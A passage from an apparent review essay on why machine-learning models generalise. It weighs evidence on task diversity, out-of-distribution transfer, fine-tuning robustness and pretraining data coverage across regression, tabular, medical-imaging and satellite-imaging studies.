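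Training on one subject can also improve performance in another. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on either 25,000 real programming-contest problems or 20,000 generated problems from four environments. Training on the generated problems led to better results on maths tests, even though there were fewer of them. Generated data therefore isn't always harmful, though the robot results might suggest it is. The two training sets differed in the source of the problems and the number of environments, so the result can't be credited to variety alone.

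Training in a single environment can still somewhat improve performance on other tasks. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in its proposed environment, built around a particular application, raised scores on five other benchmarks by 0.26 to 2.2 points. The smallest gain, on a maths competition, could easily be chance. The other four are modest, but they came without the broad set of tasks that the coverage explanation relies on.

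## Experiments in which the training tasks are known and counted

Researchers who train a language model on extra tasks know what they added, but not every task that was already in its web text. They can avoid this by training a small model from scratch on problems they generate themselves. They then know whether a test task was in the training set and how close the nearest training task was, and they can often calculate the best possible answer. But such problems look little like language or photographs, so the results may not carry over to foundation models.

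### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. An output is the sum of eight input numbers, each multiplied by its weight, plus some noise. The prompt contains up to 16 input-output examples from one task, and the transformer has to predict the output for the next input.

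Before training, the researchers created a fixed set of tasks by drawing each task's weights from a standard normal distribution. Every training prompt used a task from this set, with new inputs and new noise. They trained transformers on sets of different sizes, up to about a million tasks, and tested each transformer on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

To find out what the transformers had learned, they compared their predictions with those of two formulas. One treats the training tasks as the only tasks that exist. It averages their weights, and each task counts in proportion to:

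> exp(−squared error on the prompt's examples ÷ (2 × noise variance))

A training task that fits the examples badly has almost no effect on the prediction. No predictor does better on the training tasks, so a transformer that fully minimised its training loss would predict in the same way.

The other formula is ridge regression, which allows for any weights but treats large ones as less likely. With a single weight, it is:

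> estimated weight = sum of (input × output) ÷ (sum of squared inputs + noise variance)

No predictor does better on new tasks.

In an invented example, suppose each task has only one weight and training included two tasks, with weights 1 and −1. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment, though the noise happens to be zero in these examples. The prompt gives the outputs for inputs 1 and 2, and the model has to predict the output for input 3.

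| Task in the prompt | Outputs for inputs 1 and 2 | Right answer for input 3 | Training tasks only | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, in training | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| Weight 2, new | 2 and 4 | 6 | 3.00 | 5.71 |

On the new task, the predictor limited to training tasks picks the closer of its two weights and predicts half the correct value, and more examples wouldn't help. Ridge regression does slightly worse on the training task because it also allows for weights that weren't used in training.

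With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the predictor limited to those tasks, so it did very well on them and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its performance moved closer to that of ridge regression, and with enough tasks it matched ridge regression on tasks it had never trained on.

Raventós and colleagues then used two and four times as many training prompts without adding any tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra data made the transformer less like ridge regression, and therefore worse at new tasks. With 32,768 tasks or more, the extra data brought it closer to ridge regression and improved its performance on new tasks.

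An experiment with a smaller transformer, whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, tested whether longer training would lead models above the threshold to memorise their tasks. Below the threshold, the transformer first approached ridge regression and then moved away as training continued. Above it, the transformer kept getting closer, even when training lasted four times as long. A much longer run could still end differently, but nothing in these results suggests it.

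Alternatively, the transformer might store its training tasks only roughly, so that each one also covers similar tasks. The researchers built a predictor that blurs the training tasks in this way and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

Larger models can need more training tasks. Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised its threshold, perhaps because it could then memorise more, but widening the standard transformer had no effect. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

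### Variety without a near match

If a transformer could only do tasks close to ones it had trained on, the number of training tasks it needed would grow exponentially with the number of weights that define a task. If ten tasks are enough to leave no large gaps along one weight, two weights would require 100 tasks, eight would require 100 million, and sixteen would require 10 million billion.

The actual threshold grew far more slowly. It was about 16,000 tasks for eight weights, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, so doubling the number of weights doubled the threshold. With a million training tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at all three sizes, while the predictor limited to training tasks fell further behind as the number of weights grew.

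These results support the view that task diversity causes generalisation, but they are evidence against the explanation that it works by making training tasks overlap with new ones. If a model needed a similar training task for each new one, a set of tasks this sparse wouldn't be enough, and more data on the same tasks couldn't improve performance on new ones, as it did above the threshold. More plausibly, memorising tasks separately gets harder as their number grows, until a single general procedure is easier to learn. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in training favours the general solution, since the transformers learned it even though memorising the tasks would have given a lower training loss.

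However, the new tasks came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so any of them could have been in the training set, and by Zhai's test they were covered. A stronger experiment would test the model on tasks that could never have been in the training set.

### Tasks from outside the training region

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* uses the caps described earlier, in which each direction on a sphere is a task. With ten weights and no noise, transformers did well only inside the training cap until the cap extended about 120° from its centre. Performance outside the cap then jumped, and with wider caps transformers did about equally well in every direction, including those missing from training. Adding noise raised the threshold to about 135°.

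A cap of 120° covers 75% of an ordinary sphere and about 94% of a ten-dimensional one, but a test direction 175° from the centre is still 55° from the nearest training direction. A predictor that used that nearest direction would have an average squared error of about 0.85, hardly better than the error of 1 from always guessing zero.

The threshold was also about 120° with three weights, although the cap then covers a much smaller share of the directions. Transformers with two, three and ten layers had the same threshold. The threshold differed for other kinds of problem. It was about 135° for a classification task and between 60° and 135° for two versions of a nonlinear task.

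Neither definition of coverage discussed earlier predicts these results. Under the strict definition, directions outside the cap are never covered, so every transformer should have failed on them. The looser definition requires only that the components of a task were present in training. Under that definition, directions outside the cap are always covered, because any direction is a weighted sum of directions within even a narrow cap. Transformers trained on narrow caps should therefore have succeeded on them.

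The researchers also trained 480 models to see how the width of the cap interacts with the number of tasks, which they varied from 4 to 2,048. They plotted the results as a phase diagram, like the charts that show at which temperatures and pressures water is ice, liquid or steam. It has three regions:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Poor | Poor |
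| Many, from a narrow cap | Good | Poor |
| Many, from a wide cap | Good | Good |

The boundary for success outside the cap is diagonal, so the cap width a model needs depends partly on the number of training tasks. Training on thousands of similar tasks can teach a model to handle others like them without preparing it for different ones. This agrees with the formal bounds on task diversity, in which the least-covered direction matters more than the number of tasks.

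When the prompt contained only a few examples, however, transformers trained on narrow caps did better inside their caps than ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. Narrow training made them less general but gave them a good initial guess.

These tests varied the tasks but not the distribution of inputs, so they provide little evidence about robustness to unfamiliar inputs. The paper cites earlier work in which transformers failed when the inputs shifted, and suggests that their training inputs may not have been varied enough. Its own experiment on this also showed a transition, but a noisy one. The paper also cites failures on test tasks orthogonal to every training task.

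### Written-out reasoning on letter puzzles

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They trained language models from scratch on letter puzzles, so that nothing from web text could help. They taught the models chain-of-thought reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer.

The puzzles mainly use two operations. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Told to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. The table shows how often models got both the step and the answer right.

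| Test puzzles | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| One familiar operation and one new | 0% |
| Two new operations | 0% |

The intermediate steps and the answers often didn't match. After training on three of the four possible pairs, models tested on F2 followed by F2 wrote the correct intermediate step every time but almost never the correct answer. Models trained only on F1 followed by F2 and tested on the reverse order got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. The order of these operations doesn't affect the final letters, so the models could apply them in the order used in training and still get the right answer.

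Changes in length caused equally complete failures. Models trained on four-letter strings got every four-letter puzzle right and none with two, three, five or six letters. Given five letters, one model produced four. Arranging the training data to include a range of text lengths did improve results on other lengths, which slightly supports the case for variety.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing pieces of the prompt. Accuracy fell as they made more changes, particularly to the letters or the names of the operations. But deleting an operation turns a two-step puzzle into a one-step puzzle, so the format test partly repeats the length test.

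The smallest models had only 62,000 parameters, but the researchers found the same pattern in models with up to 3 billion. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the puzzles, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion. Both then solved all the familiar puzzles, but on puzzles with a new pair of familiar operations, Llama 3 solved only 8.52% and Qwen3 0.01%. All these models are small by the standards of 2026, so the results only partly answer the objection that the models tested were too small.

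A more serious weakness is the lack of variety in training. In the tests on new pairs, models had trained on at most three pairs of operations. The regression transformers still did badly on new tasks after training on 64 tasks, and needed thousands to do as well as possible. The two settings aren't directly comparable, but the threshold results would lead one to expect a model of any size to fail after training on three tasks. Changing the number of operations from two to several hundred would be a much better test than making the network larger.

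Some of the puzzles were also impossible. A regression prompt contains examples of the new task, whereas a puzzle contains only the names of the operations. A model trained only on F1 could not work out what F2 means, and neither could a person, so both scores of 0% in the table were inevitable. But the failure on new pairs of familiar operations is evidence of poor generalisation, because those models had the information they needed.

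The results for Llama and Qwen are hard to interpret for a different reason. Both models had broad pretraining, but the researchers then fine-tuned them for 24,000 steps on a narrow set of puzzles, which may have overridden more general abilities. Explaining the operations in words to a model without this fine-tuning would be more informative.

Models that failed on an unseen combination quickly learned to handle it when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues describe such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly expands the range of familiar cases. That may be right, but models that need so few examples may already have most of the skills involved.

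They also offer a theoretical argument, based on this bound:

> test error ≤ training error + 2 × largest possible error × distance + sampling error

The distance is 0 if the training and test distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At 1, the bound is higher than the largest possible error, so complete failure is possible but not implied. In the regression experiments with caps, ten examples without noise are normally enough to identify a direction exactly, so full prompts from inside and outside the cap don't overlap. Transformers trained on wide caps still succeeded outside them.

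### Counting tasks in real tables

Researchers can also count tasks drawn from real data. In a table, any column can be the target, and any set of the other columns can be the features used to predict it. A table with 10 columns therefore provides about 5,000 tasks, and one with 20 columns about 10 million.

Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, used experiments of this kind to study models that predict from tables, learning in context from labelled rows to predict the labels of other rows. Developers usually pretrain these models on millions of artificial tables or large collections of real ones, assuming that only very diverse data can prepare them for unfamiliar tables.

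The researchers instead pretrained each model on a single real table. They did this with 88 tables and tested every model on 107 others. A model trained only on MNIST's handwritten digits, laid out as a table of pixel values, still predicted Californian house prices well. Another, trained only on a table about colleges, performed almost as well as a random forest, a standard method that trains separately on each dataset.

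Tables from the same field as the test were no better for pretraining than tables from other fields, and tables that worked well for one test tended to work well for most others. The best predictor of a table's usefulness was its number of columns, while the number of rows hardly mattered. When the researchers removed about 70% of the columns from the colleges table, performance dropped to roughly that of a simple linear model. Performance stayed close to that of the random forest even when they removed more than 70% of the rows.

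Adding columns to a table adds information as well as tasks, so the researchers separated the two. They kept all of a table's rows and columns but limited how many tasks (combinations of target and features) the model could train on. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For every table tested, models trained on five tasks scored barely above 0.5, while those trained on tens of thousands did well. The amount of data in the table stayed the same, so it can't explain the improvement.

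A likely reason is that a model can memorise five fixed relationships and ignore the examples in its prompt, but has to use the examples when there are tens of thousands of relationships. The result also makes Cong and Zhao's way of counting tasks look more useful than it did earlier, because Shaheen and colleagues count columns in much the same way, and their count did predict transfer.

Shaheen and colleagues argue that their results contradict the view that pretraining has to cover the tasks a model will be used for. They think the models learn to find the rows in the prompt that most resemble the new row and to combine their labels, a method that would work on almost any table. A defender of the coverage view could reply that predicting one column from others is always the same task. But then training on a table of digits would count as covering house-price prediction, and the explanation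 could no longer help a developer decide which data to collect.

The results are also hard to explain by breadth of subject matter, since a single table has very little. Variety across tables still helped when the researchers trained on a collection of 1,732. Keeping only the 607 tables with at least 30 columns lowered the R² on regression tests from 0.815 to 0.789, even though tables with many columns had been the best to train on individually. Removing duplicate tables made no difference, but removing redundant or mostly empty columns raised R² slightly, to 0.828 at best, so the quality of the tasks matters as well as their number.

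### From one source to twenty

Adding data sources usually means more training as well as more variety, as it did in the robot experiments. In *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization*, Wu, Yu and Yang (2026) trained versions of their model, UNICON, on 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 data sources, keeping the design, size and total training compute the same. UNICON forecasts measurements such as river flow or traffic. Its prompt contains examples from one system, each pairing past measurements with later ones, and the model then forecasts from a new stretch of measurements.

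The versions trained on one source did well on that source and poorly elsewhere. Adding sources improved forecasts for unfamiliar systems, including three from fields absent from training: air quality, visits to Wikipedia's mathematics pages and disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. On the Wikipedia data, the 20-source model did about as well as a specialist model trained on that data.

This breadth only slightly reduced performance on the training sources. The 20-source version used only about a twentieth of its compute on each source, yet on traffic and American rivers it did nearly as well as models trained with the full compute on that source alone. Models trained on just one of these two sources with a twentieth of the compute did much worse. Training on the other 19 sources must therefore have made up for most of the missing training, which would be hard to explain if what the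 model learned from each source applied only to that source.

Wu and colleagues also checked that UNICON was using the examples in its prompt. Errors rose when they paired past measurements with the wrong outcomes. Randomly chosen examples with the right outcomes worked better, and examples similar to the current situation worked best. For the three absent fields, one similar example gave most of the benefit of five. The model was therefore learning something about each new system from the prompt, rather than relying only on patterns from training.

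The versions used equal compute, but twenty sources contain more distinct measurements than one, so the versions differed in the amount of distinct data as well as its variety. The researchers tested only particular combinations of sources, and say their results don't establish a general scaling law.

Data from a new field can still contain patterns the model saw in training. The 20 training sources included New York subway ridership and bicycle hire, which probably follow a weekly cycle, and visits to Wikipedia's mathematics pages may follow one too. Retraining UNICON with other sources in place of those two would show how much its success on the Wikipedia data depends on them.

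## Robustness after fine-tuning and in field use

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before using it for a particular job, and the evidence is mixed on whether its robustness survives. CLIP lost almost all its effective robustness when Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to ImageNet's labels, but Ramanujan and colleagues' pretrained models still had effective robustness after fine-tuning on wildlife photographs. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) looked for a rule that predicts when pretraining will still help.

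They fitted the line to 78 public image models trained on ImageNet from scratch. They then tested 55 public models that developers had pretrained on other data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images. Some of the 55 scored well above the line on ImageNet-Sketch, but on ImageNetV2 none scored more than 1.80 points above it.

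### Unfamiliar inputs and biased training data

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to tell cats from dogs using daytime photographs, in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If users then submit photographs taken at night, the shift is *out-of-support*, because the fine-tuning distribution contains essentially no such pictures. If they submit daytime photographs in which most of the cats are outdoors, the shift is *in-support*. Any of those pictures could have been in the fine-tuning data, but a model that learned to treat an indoor background as a sign of a cat will often be wrong.

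Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining helps with out-of-support shifts but not with in-support ones. They call this help with "extrapolation", meaning extrapolation beyond the fine-tuning data. The pretraining set may still have contained millions of examples of what the fine-tuning data lacked, such as night photographs, so their results don't distinguish between the coverage and extrapolation explanations.

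### What fine-tuning leaves alone

The idea comes from a theorem about logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means one class and a negative total means the other. Training by gradient descent starts from initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss. Each adjustment is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so if one of the input numbers is zero in every training example, its weight keeps its initial value.

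The theorem generalises this from single weights to directions:

> final weights = weights fixed by the fine-tuning data + the part of the initial weights at right angles to every fine-tuning input

The loss has a single minimum along the directions that the fine-tuning data span, so training ends there whatever the initial weights. Pretraining can change the result only through those initial weights, so its influence survives only in the other directions.

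In an invented example, a model takes two input numbers. The first is +1 for a photograph taken indoors and −1 for one taken outdoors. The second describes eyes reflecting a camera flash at night, and is +1 for a cat's eyes, −1 for a dog's, and 0 in any daytime photograph. A positive weighted sum means "cat". The fine-tuning set has eight daytime photographs, with three cats and one dog indoors and one cat and three dogs outdoors. The loss is lowest when the model gives an indoor animal a 75% chance of being a cat, which requires a weight of ln 3, or about 1.10, on the first input.

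| | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0 and 0 | 0.3 and 2 |
| Weights after fine-tuning | 1.10 and 0 | 1.10 and 2 |
| Total for a cat outdoors by day | −1.10, "dog" | −1.10, "dog" |
| Total for a cat outdoors at night | −1.10, "dog" | 0.90, "cat" |

Fine-tuning replaced whatever the pretrained model had learned about indoor scenes, so both models make the same mistake by day. The pretrained model kept what it had learned about eyes because none of the fine-tuning photographs involved them.

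Weights that survive fine-tuning can also do harm. With an initial second weight of −2, the pretrained model would do worse at night than the one trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a real case. A model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, was highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 wasn't particularly sensitive to them.

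The theorem applies only when the loss has a minimum, which excludes data that the classifier can separate perfectly, and large networks often fit their training data perfectly. Fine-tuning also changes a network's features, so no direction is guaranteed to stay unchanged. The theorem's predictions therefore need to be tested on foundation models.

### Testing the prediction on images

The cleanest test added coloured tints to ImageNet photographs. In one version, only the test photographs had tints, chosen at random, which made the shift out-of-support. In the other, half the fine-tuning photographs had a tint specific to their class and half had a random one. The test tints were again random, so the shift was in-support, but a model could have learned to rely on tints that no longer predicted the class.

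Both versions used the same kind of test photographs and differed only in the fine-tuning data. CLIP and another pretrained model had substantial effective robustness when the tints were new, but close to none when the tints had been misleading during fine-tuning. Similarly, in two further tests, pretraining helped with upside-down photographs but not when common and rare classes swapped frequencies.

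In one exception, pretraining helped somewhat when 90% of the fine-tuning photographs had their class's colour, possibly because random tints were so rare that they were almost unfamiliar. Very gentle fine-tuning also preserved some robustness to misleading tints, but it generally gave lower accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test.

Natural shifts mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to split each test set by whether an image could plausibly have come from ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones, even after an adjustment for difficulty. The comparison for sketches is very uneven, though, since only 162 of the 50,889 were familiar.

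On ImageNetV2, pretraining helped very little with either group. The classifier had put 81% of the photographs in the unfamiliar group, although the two groups are hard to tell apart by eye. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNetV2's pictures are harder rather than stranger. That is reasonable, but it means that pretraining doesn't help with every out-of-support input. The input also has to differ in a way that causes mistakes and that pretraining prepared the model for.

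Satellite images gave a more realistic test, because they combine both problems. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and models do worst on regions with few training examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared pretraining with a method that retrains only a model's final layer, giving every region equal weight. Each made models more robust in the worst region, and using both helped most. They mostly corrected different images, as one would expect if they fix different problems. (The retraining used validation images from outside the training distribution, so it may have done a little more than remove bias.)

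### Fine-tuning on 64 photographs

If pretraining handles unfamiliar inputs, a fine-tuning set can be small and narrow as long as it isn't biased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, by having models classify people as blond or not blond. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can do well by assuming that men are not blond. To detect this shortcut, they measured accuracy separately for blond and non-blond women and men, and used the lowest of the four results.

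Models trained from scratch on CelebA had high overall accuracy but did very badly on their worst group. Despite its broad pretraining, a CLIP model fine-tuned on CelebA was hardly more robust than the trend line for those models predicted.

The researchers then built a set of 64 pictures by taking 32 photographs of women and adding an edited copy of each, with the other hair colour and everything else unchanged. Age, hairstyle and other features were then equally common among blond and non-blond pictures, so none of them could predict hair colour. CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 pictures had high accuracy and high effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on such pictures were also robust but much less accurate, even when trained on many more of them.

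The fine-tuning set contained no men, yet the pretrained model generalised to men better than models trained from scratch did. The theorem suggests this is because gender never varied in the set, so fine-tuning did little to change how the model handled it. Editing the photographs helped but wasn't essential, since 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also produced an accurate and robust model.

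The paper's most useful result for a developer is that broad pretraining helps with inputs missing from the fine-tuning data but doesn't correct a misleading pattern in that data. This result also weakens the case for Zhai's decision to study only subpopulation shift in foundation models, because those shifts are usually in-support, and pretraining did almost nothing for in-support shifts.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that dataset bias is a fundamental limitation that more pretraining data or larger models can't overcome. Their evidence supports this for models fully fine-tuned on biased data. A zero-shot model never trains on the biased dataset, so it can't pick up that dataset's bias. They acknowledge that combining a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one can help for this reason. The zero-shot model's pretraining data may have its own biases.

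### When fine-tuning destroys robustness

At worst, pretraining has so far failed to help, but Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, found cases where models with the broadest pretraining ended up the least robust. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tune a model on one version and test it on the other seven, repeating this for each of the eight.

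The table shows average accuracy for one network design, ViT-B/16, calculated from the paper's results. Every model was fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs before the benchmark began.

| Pretraining data | Before | After fine-tuning the whole model | After training only the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.8% | 43.1% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | 56.6% | 51.1% | 56.3% |
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 60.6% | 22.6% | 58.6% |
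| LAION-2B | 60.4% | 22.3% | 58.4% |

The two models that started out best lost 38 points and finished far behind a model pretrained on ImageNet alone. They were also the only two of the four trained on captions, so Hwang and colleagues compared CLIP models pretrained on different amounts of LAION. These models lost an average of 7.3 points when pretrained on 100 million images, 23.8 on 400 million and 33.0 on two billion. Caption training alone therefore doesn't explain the 38-point drop.

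Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the collapse either, since the models that collapsed learned the fine-tuning set more slowly than the ImageNet-21k model did. The sketches and cartoons don't seem to be the cause, because fine-tuning on ordinary photographs from ImageNet's validation set had a similar effect.

A shortage of fine-tuning data was a major factor. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION-2B model on only a few ImageNet photographs per class, its accuracy fell sharply on ordinary ImageNet photographs as well as on the shifted tests. The model was losing its skills in general, much as the kitchen robot lost the ability to do single-skill tasks after training on combined ones. Larger pretraining sets make this loss worse, and Hwang and colleagues don't know why.

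That seems to conflict with the hair-colour result, where CLIP needed only 64 pictures, but the training procedures differed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose among several very small learning rates and started from a zero-shot classifier that already worked and had only two classes. Hwang and colleagues used one standard recipe for every model, though they report that forgetting also occurred with a much smaller learning rate. Small fine-tuning sets evidently aren't always destructive, but nobody has run both procedures on the same task to find out why the results differ.

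Methods that train fewer weights avoided most of the damage. Scores for the two largest-scale models fell by just 2 points when only the final layer was trained, and by 3.6 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models still left losses of 16 to 22 points. Pretraining had given the models what they needed to do well on these tests, and ordinary fine-tuning removed it.

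### How much of the score comes from pretraining?

Researchers have designed many fine-tuning methods for domain generalisation, in which a model trains on several domains and then faces a new one, such as sketches. Scores have risen a lot, but most recent methods start from CLIP, whose pretraining data may include sketches. Teterwak and colleagues investigated whether the gains came from better methods or just from a better starting model.

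The researchers took the test images from five standard collections and grouped them by how well CLIP matched each image to its correct label before fine-tuning. This measure had predicted accuracy well. They discarded the images with the lowest match, many of which had wrong labels, and those with the highest, which often had the answer written in the picture. The table gives average accuracy on the rest.

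| Method | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP zero-shot | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, a recent method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on related domains made CLIP perform worse than zero-shot CLIP. The best methods improved on zero-shot CLIP, and most of them work partly by keeping the model close to its pretrained state. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what the model learned in pretraining and add little that is new and general.

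That is a fair summary of four of the collections. Averaged over those four, CLIPood came within half a point of the model trained on the test domain for well-matched images, and within 8 points for poorly matched ones. The fifth, TerraIncognita, consists of pictures from wildlife cameras. On its well-matched images, zero-shot CLIP scored only 36.8%, CLIPood scored 63.5%, and a model trained on the test cameras scored 93.4%. Fine-tuning on other cameras clearly improved accuracy on new ones, so pretraining doesn't account for the whole score. But CLIPood was still 29.9 points behind the model trained on the test cameras, a far larger gap than in the other collections.

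### One shift and then another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether a fine-tuned model's good result on one shifted dataset carries over to others in natural language inference. They fine-tuned two families of language model, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples or fewer from one dataset, then tested them on seven others.

The largest OPT model tested, with 30 billion parameters, scored 96.1% on the dataset it was trained on and 86.0% on one of the others. On PAWS, which pairs sentences that share most of their words, it scored 49.7%, where guessing would give 50%. OLMo2 with 32 billion parameters scored 69.6% on PAWS but only 60.7% on a set of science questions where OPT scored 76.8%, so neither model was more robust on both tests.

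To remove the effect of general ability, the researchers saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and predicted each copy's score on a shifted test from its score on the standard one, a method similar to the one used to measure effective robustness. Copies that beat the prediction on one shifted test sometimes beat it on another and sometimes fell below it. The same two tests could be positively related for one model and negatively related for another. Larger models showed no clearer pattern.

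This comparison is between stages of fine-tuning, so it doesn't rule out that a better-pretrained model would be more robust in general. It also covers only one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters. But it's a good reason to distrust claims of general robustness based on one test set, including the many claims about CLIP that rest largely on its results on sketches.

### Scans from other hospitals

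The Stanford report noted in 2021 that pretraining on everyday photographs had done little for large medical-image models. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained models on 2.1 million three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. They fine-tuned the models to mark organs or diseased tissue on one dataset, then tested them on another that differed in hospital, scanner, scanning procedure or patient group.

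They did this for seven pairs of datasets. The Dice score measures how closely the area a model marks overlaps the area an expert marks, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Same dataset | Different dataset | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | About 80.5 | 70.4 | 87.4% |
| nnFoundation, convolutional version | 84.4 | 74.9 | 88.8% |
| Merlin, an earlier foundation model | 81.4 | 70.5 | 86.7% |
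| CURIA, an earlier foundation model | 71.7 | 62.7 | 87.5% |

(The first score for training from scratch follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Pretraining raised the score in an unfamiliar setting by 4.5 points, a worthwhile gain for a hospital, but it raised the score in the familiar setting by nearly as much. The share of the familiar-setting score that the model kept in the unfamiliar setting hardly changed. Pretraining therefore mostly made the model better in general, and reduced its sensitivity to the shift only slightly, if at all. Harsy and colleagues didn't fit a line relating the two scores across ordinary models, so their results don't give a measure of effective robustness.

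They removed 88,477 scans that duplicated material in the test collections or other known benchmarks, which addresses sample contamination. But the pretraining set drew on 125 sources, so it probably still included many of the scanner types and procedures used in the tests. Even so, robustness improved only modestly, somewhat less than the coverage explanation would suggest. The researchers say they can't tell whether the improvement came from the amount of data, its diversity, the mix of scan types or the cleaning, because separating these would require several full-scale retraining runs.

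The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from partner hospitals and companies, which fine-tuned and tested the models on their own data without sharing that data with the core team. Pretraining helped by varying amounts across these settings, and helped most where there were few labelled scans. These tests all used existing scans, and nobody has yet tested the models prospectively in clinical work.

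For classifying whole scans, pretraining made the convolutional version worse than training from scratch, but it improved the transformer version by 8.3 points on a different measure, AUROC. Both versions were pretrained on the same scans by filling in hidden parts, so the breadth of the data can't explain why only the transformer improved.

### Satellite images from other continents

The example of mapping poverty in Malawi assumed that pretraining should include images of the place where people will use the model. Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain Where?*, tested that assumption for whole continents. They pretrained the same satellite-image model, SatMAE, on seven sets of about 700,000 images each. Six sets came from a single continent, and the seventh drew equally on all six. They then adapted each model to labelled images from around the world:

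| Pretraining images | Accuracy, training only the final layer | Accuracy, fine-tuning the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 33% | 66% |
| North America | 32% | 63% |
| South America | 27% | 62% |
| Asia | 27% | 60% |
| All six continents | 23% | 54% |
| Oceania | 23% | 46% |
| Africa | 15% | 30% |
| None | 12% | 22% |

The task was to recognise types of place, such as a solar farm or an amusement park. The European set also came first on estimating population, mapping land cover and a group of smaller tasks, though sometimes by only a couple of points. The global set did worse than four of the single-continent sets, even though the test was global.

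Pretraining on images from the same continent as the task didn't help much either. Kaur and colleagues repeated the place-recognition test with labelled images from one continent at a time. Pretraining on a continent's own images beat pretraining on European images only for North America. For tasks in Africa, for example, pretraining on African images was no better than pretraining on European ones.

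If coverage means including images from the place of use, these results are strong evidence against the coverage explanation. But continents may be the wrong measure of coverage, because European images may contain more of the roads, fields and buildings that the tasks involve, wherever the test images come from. Kaur and colleagues found some support for the related idea that variety within each image matters. Across ten pretraining sets, performance correlated at 0.84 with how varied the pixel values were within each image, but only at 0.30 to 0.43 with the spread of images across continents, natural habitats or types of land. Ten sets are too few to establish the cause, and a varied image could help because it covers more kinds of scene or because it is a harder training example.

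Extra labelled data reduced the differences between pretraining sets but did not remove them. After fine-tuning on 700,000 labelled images, as many as each model had seen in pretraining, the models from the best and worst pretraining sets still differed by more than 10 points.

The finding may not hold for other models. Kaur and colleagues used only one, and an earlier study by several of the same researchers found that balanced sets often did better than sets from a single region.

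## Explanations other than coverage

Training data that resembled the test can't easily explain some of the results so far, such as the success of European satellite images in preparing a model for tasks in Africa. Researchers have proposed other explanations: training may favour solutions that transfer, or models may recombine familiar parts, learn general procedures, or adapt while in use. (CLIP's captions were another candidate, but they added little robustness in the retraining experiments.)

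### A bias towards solutions that transfer

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same data equally well. Training tends to end at some kinds of setting rather than others, and this tendency is called its *implicit bias*. If that bias favours widely useful features, a model may do well on new tasks for reasons unrelated to what its data contained. Two models with the same data and the same pretraining loss could then perform differently on a new task, and coverage couldn't explain the difference because it would be the same for both.

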